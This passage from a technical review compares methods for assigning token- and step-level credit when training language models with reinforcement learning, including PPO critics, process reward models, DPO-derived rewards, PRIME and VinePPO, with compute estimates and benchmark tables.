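Researchers judge individual tokens or steps with several kinds of trained model and one method based on sampling. The operation counts are again our estimates for 7-billion-parameter models and 500-token inputs.

| Approach | What developers train | New labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's critic | a value model, alongside the policy | none | 28 trillion operations per response |
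| Span or step reward model | a reward model, in advance | human judgements or sampled continuations | collecting the labels |
| Extra preference stage | a second language model, in advance | none | 56 trillion operations per preference pair |
| PRIME | a reward model, alongside the policy | checks of final answers | at least 21 trillion operations per response |
| VinePPO | no critic | none | hundreds of trillions of operations per response |

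#### PPO's critic

Developers still need a critic when they use ABC, RED or SCAR with PPO. The critic accounts for 40% of the operations in the estimate above. Training it in the usual way also takes about 112 GB of memory for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, compared with 14 GB for a frozen model of the same size. Li and colleagues need a second critic when they use the learned rule to combine helpfulness and harm, for a total of six models.

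Only developers who already use PPO can therefore add ABC or RED with almost no extra computation. RLOO, which has no critic, takes about 42 trillion operations per response. RED's clearest gains came with PPO, but switching from RLOO to PPO with RED would raise the number of operations by two thirds.

Chan and colleagues train a critic with fewer resources by using a value head, a small extra layer that reads the policy's hidden states. They also compress the larger models' weights to 4 bits and train only small adapters, a technique called QLoRA. This let them run all their experiments on a single 48 GB GPU.

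#### Labels for spans and steps

Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (not the P2T team) had people label short passages of text and used those labels to train reward models. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for individual steps in math solutions. Cao and colleagues credit both with showing that detailed rewards work better than a single reward for the whole response, but describe the labels as expensive.

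Developers can replace human labels with sampled continuations if a program can check the final answer. Math-Shepherd, a method Wu and colleagues describe, finishes a solution several times from each step and labels the step with the proportion of correct answers. With ten steps, eight continuations per step and an average of 250 tokens per continuation, labelling one solution takes about 280 trillion operations. SCAR uses over four times as many operations to split one response into 16 units, and it has to repeat the work for every new response.

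The resulting datasets are large. VisualPRM, which P2T uses for problems with images, was trained on 400,000 samples, and the URSA project's 8-billion-parameter model on more than a million. P2T is "training-free" only in the sense that it uses such a model after others have trained it.

#### An extra round of preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use a DPO-trained model to produce token rewards for PPO. In its basic form, the reward compares the token's probability under the DPO model with its probability under the reference model:

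$$\tilde r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If DPO finds the best policy for a score $r(x,y)$, these rewards add up to $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so the split is sum-preserving.

An exact DPO solution allows only one division of the reward across tokens, although Li and colleagues argue that DPO can represent any division because its loss depends only on the total for each response. DPO's rewards come from the model's probabilities, and once the probability of every complete response is fixed, so is the probability of each token. The loss for an ordinary reward model, by contrast, leaves the prefix scores open, which is RED's main weakness.

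For example, let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reference model follows "not" with "bad" or "good" with equal probability. If the response with "bad" scores 1.0 and the one with "good" scores −1.4, the best policy writes "bad" 92% of the time. "Bad" then gets a reward of $\log(0.92/0.5) = 0.61$ and "good" gets −1.79. These rewards differ by 2.4, as do the two responses' scores.

Training the DPO model on one preference pair takes about 56 trillion operations, compared with 42 trillion for an ordinary reward model. If training time rises in proportion, this extra stage would take about 13 hours in Li and colleagues' question-answering set-up. The DPO model also has to process every response during reinforcement learning.

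Li and colleagues didn't test Zhong and colleagues' method, but they trained models with DPO alone. In question answering, the LLaMA model reached a reward of 1.94, compared with 1.46 for PPO with the terminal reward. But with LLaMA3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers in 83% of comparisons and the DPO model's in only 10.5%. A DPO model this poor would be a doubtful source of token rewards. The LLaMA3 DPO model also lost to the starting model on summaries, by 58.0% to 41.5%, which Li and colleagues suggest may be due to low-quality preference data.

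#### Updating the reward model during training

PRIME also uses the difference between two models' log-probabilities as the token reward, but it updates its reward model throughout reinforcement learning, using only checks of the final answers. The reward model can therefore adapt as the policy changes. This requires training an additional model, which needs about as much memory as a PPO critic.

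In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, PRIME's gain over GRPO came entirely from mathematics, where it did better on all four tests. On the two coding tests it did worse:

| Rewards from | CodeForces | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| PRIME | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| SPRO | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with P2T | 32.3 | 35.8 |

SPRO, which trains no reward model, did better than PRIME on all six tests, so PRIME's extra training brought no visible advantage in this comparison. But these results come from a paper introducing a competing method.

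Wu and colleagues also describe two methods that train explicit token-level models. TVM learns from sampled solutions to predict each token's chance of leading to a correct answer. OREAL trains its model so that the average token score matches the result for the whole response.

#### Sampling continuations

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic's predictions with sampled continuations. The policy finishes the response several times from an intermediate point, and the average result estimates the value of that point. The difference between two neighbouring estimates gives an estimate of the advantage.

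Writing eight continuations from each of 16 points takes about 450 trillion operations per response, or about 1,300 trillion in total if a reward model has to score them. SCAR takes about 1,200 trillion for 16 units, so developers with enough compute for SCAR have almost enough to estimate advantages directly. At 16 units, sampling would probably also take longer than SCAR, since writing text is slower than scoring it. With more units, sampling needs less compute than SCAR, because its compute grows in proportion to the number of units while SCAR's grows with the square.

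The estimates are noisy. If final scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.5. This noise shrinks as the number of continuations grows, unlike the errors an ordinary reward model makes on unfinished text.

Zhang regards critics, process reward models and judges as proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against such continuations or against deliberate changes to the text. He also warns that feeding the same text back into a model may not restore its exact state, and recommends repeating identical runs to measure the resulting noise. Sampling is harder for agents that use tools. In one software-engineering set-up he cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. To resume such a task partway through, developers would also have to restore the files and programs the agent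 was using.

### When training is worth the cost

The papers on ABC, RED and SCAR don't compare their methods with a trained span-level or token-level reward model, so we can't say how much quality developers lose on summaries and dialogue by avoiding the extra training.

Training is easiest to justify for developers who are about to train a reward model anyway. They can add Nikulkov's two terms to the loss. These terms need no new labels and should take little extra computation, because the model already produces all the hidden states. They can then apply RED's rule to the improved prefix scores.

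Anyone with a downloaded reward model can try RED with PPO at almost no cost, but the prefix scores are worth checking first. One way is to cut 100 responses at four points each and sample eight continuations from each point, which would take about as many operations as ordinary PPO on 480 responses. If the prefix scores don't predict the average final scores of the continuations, retraining the reward model is a better use of money than a long reinforcement learning run with misleading token rewards.

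When a program checks the answers, there is usually no reward model to split, so developers need another way to assign credit within a response. They can use an existing process reward model if it is reliable for their problems. Otherwise, they can train one on sampled continuations. This becomes more worthwhile as the number of reinforcement learning responses grows, because developers collect the labels once and then need only one forward pass per response. But if the policy improves a lot, it may start to make mistakes that the labelled solutions didn't contain. Developers would then have to collect new labels or update the process reward model during training, as PRIME does.

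Human labels are worth paying for when people can spot errors that don't affect the reward model's score. If a reward model gives the same score to a biography with the right date of birth and one with the wrong date, none of the four methods can reliably identify the wrong date as the mistake. A person can mark the date as false, and a new reward model can be trained on that label.
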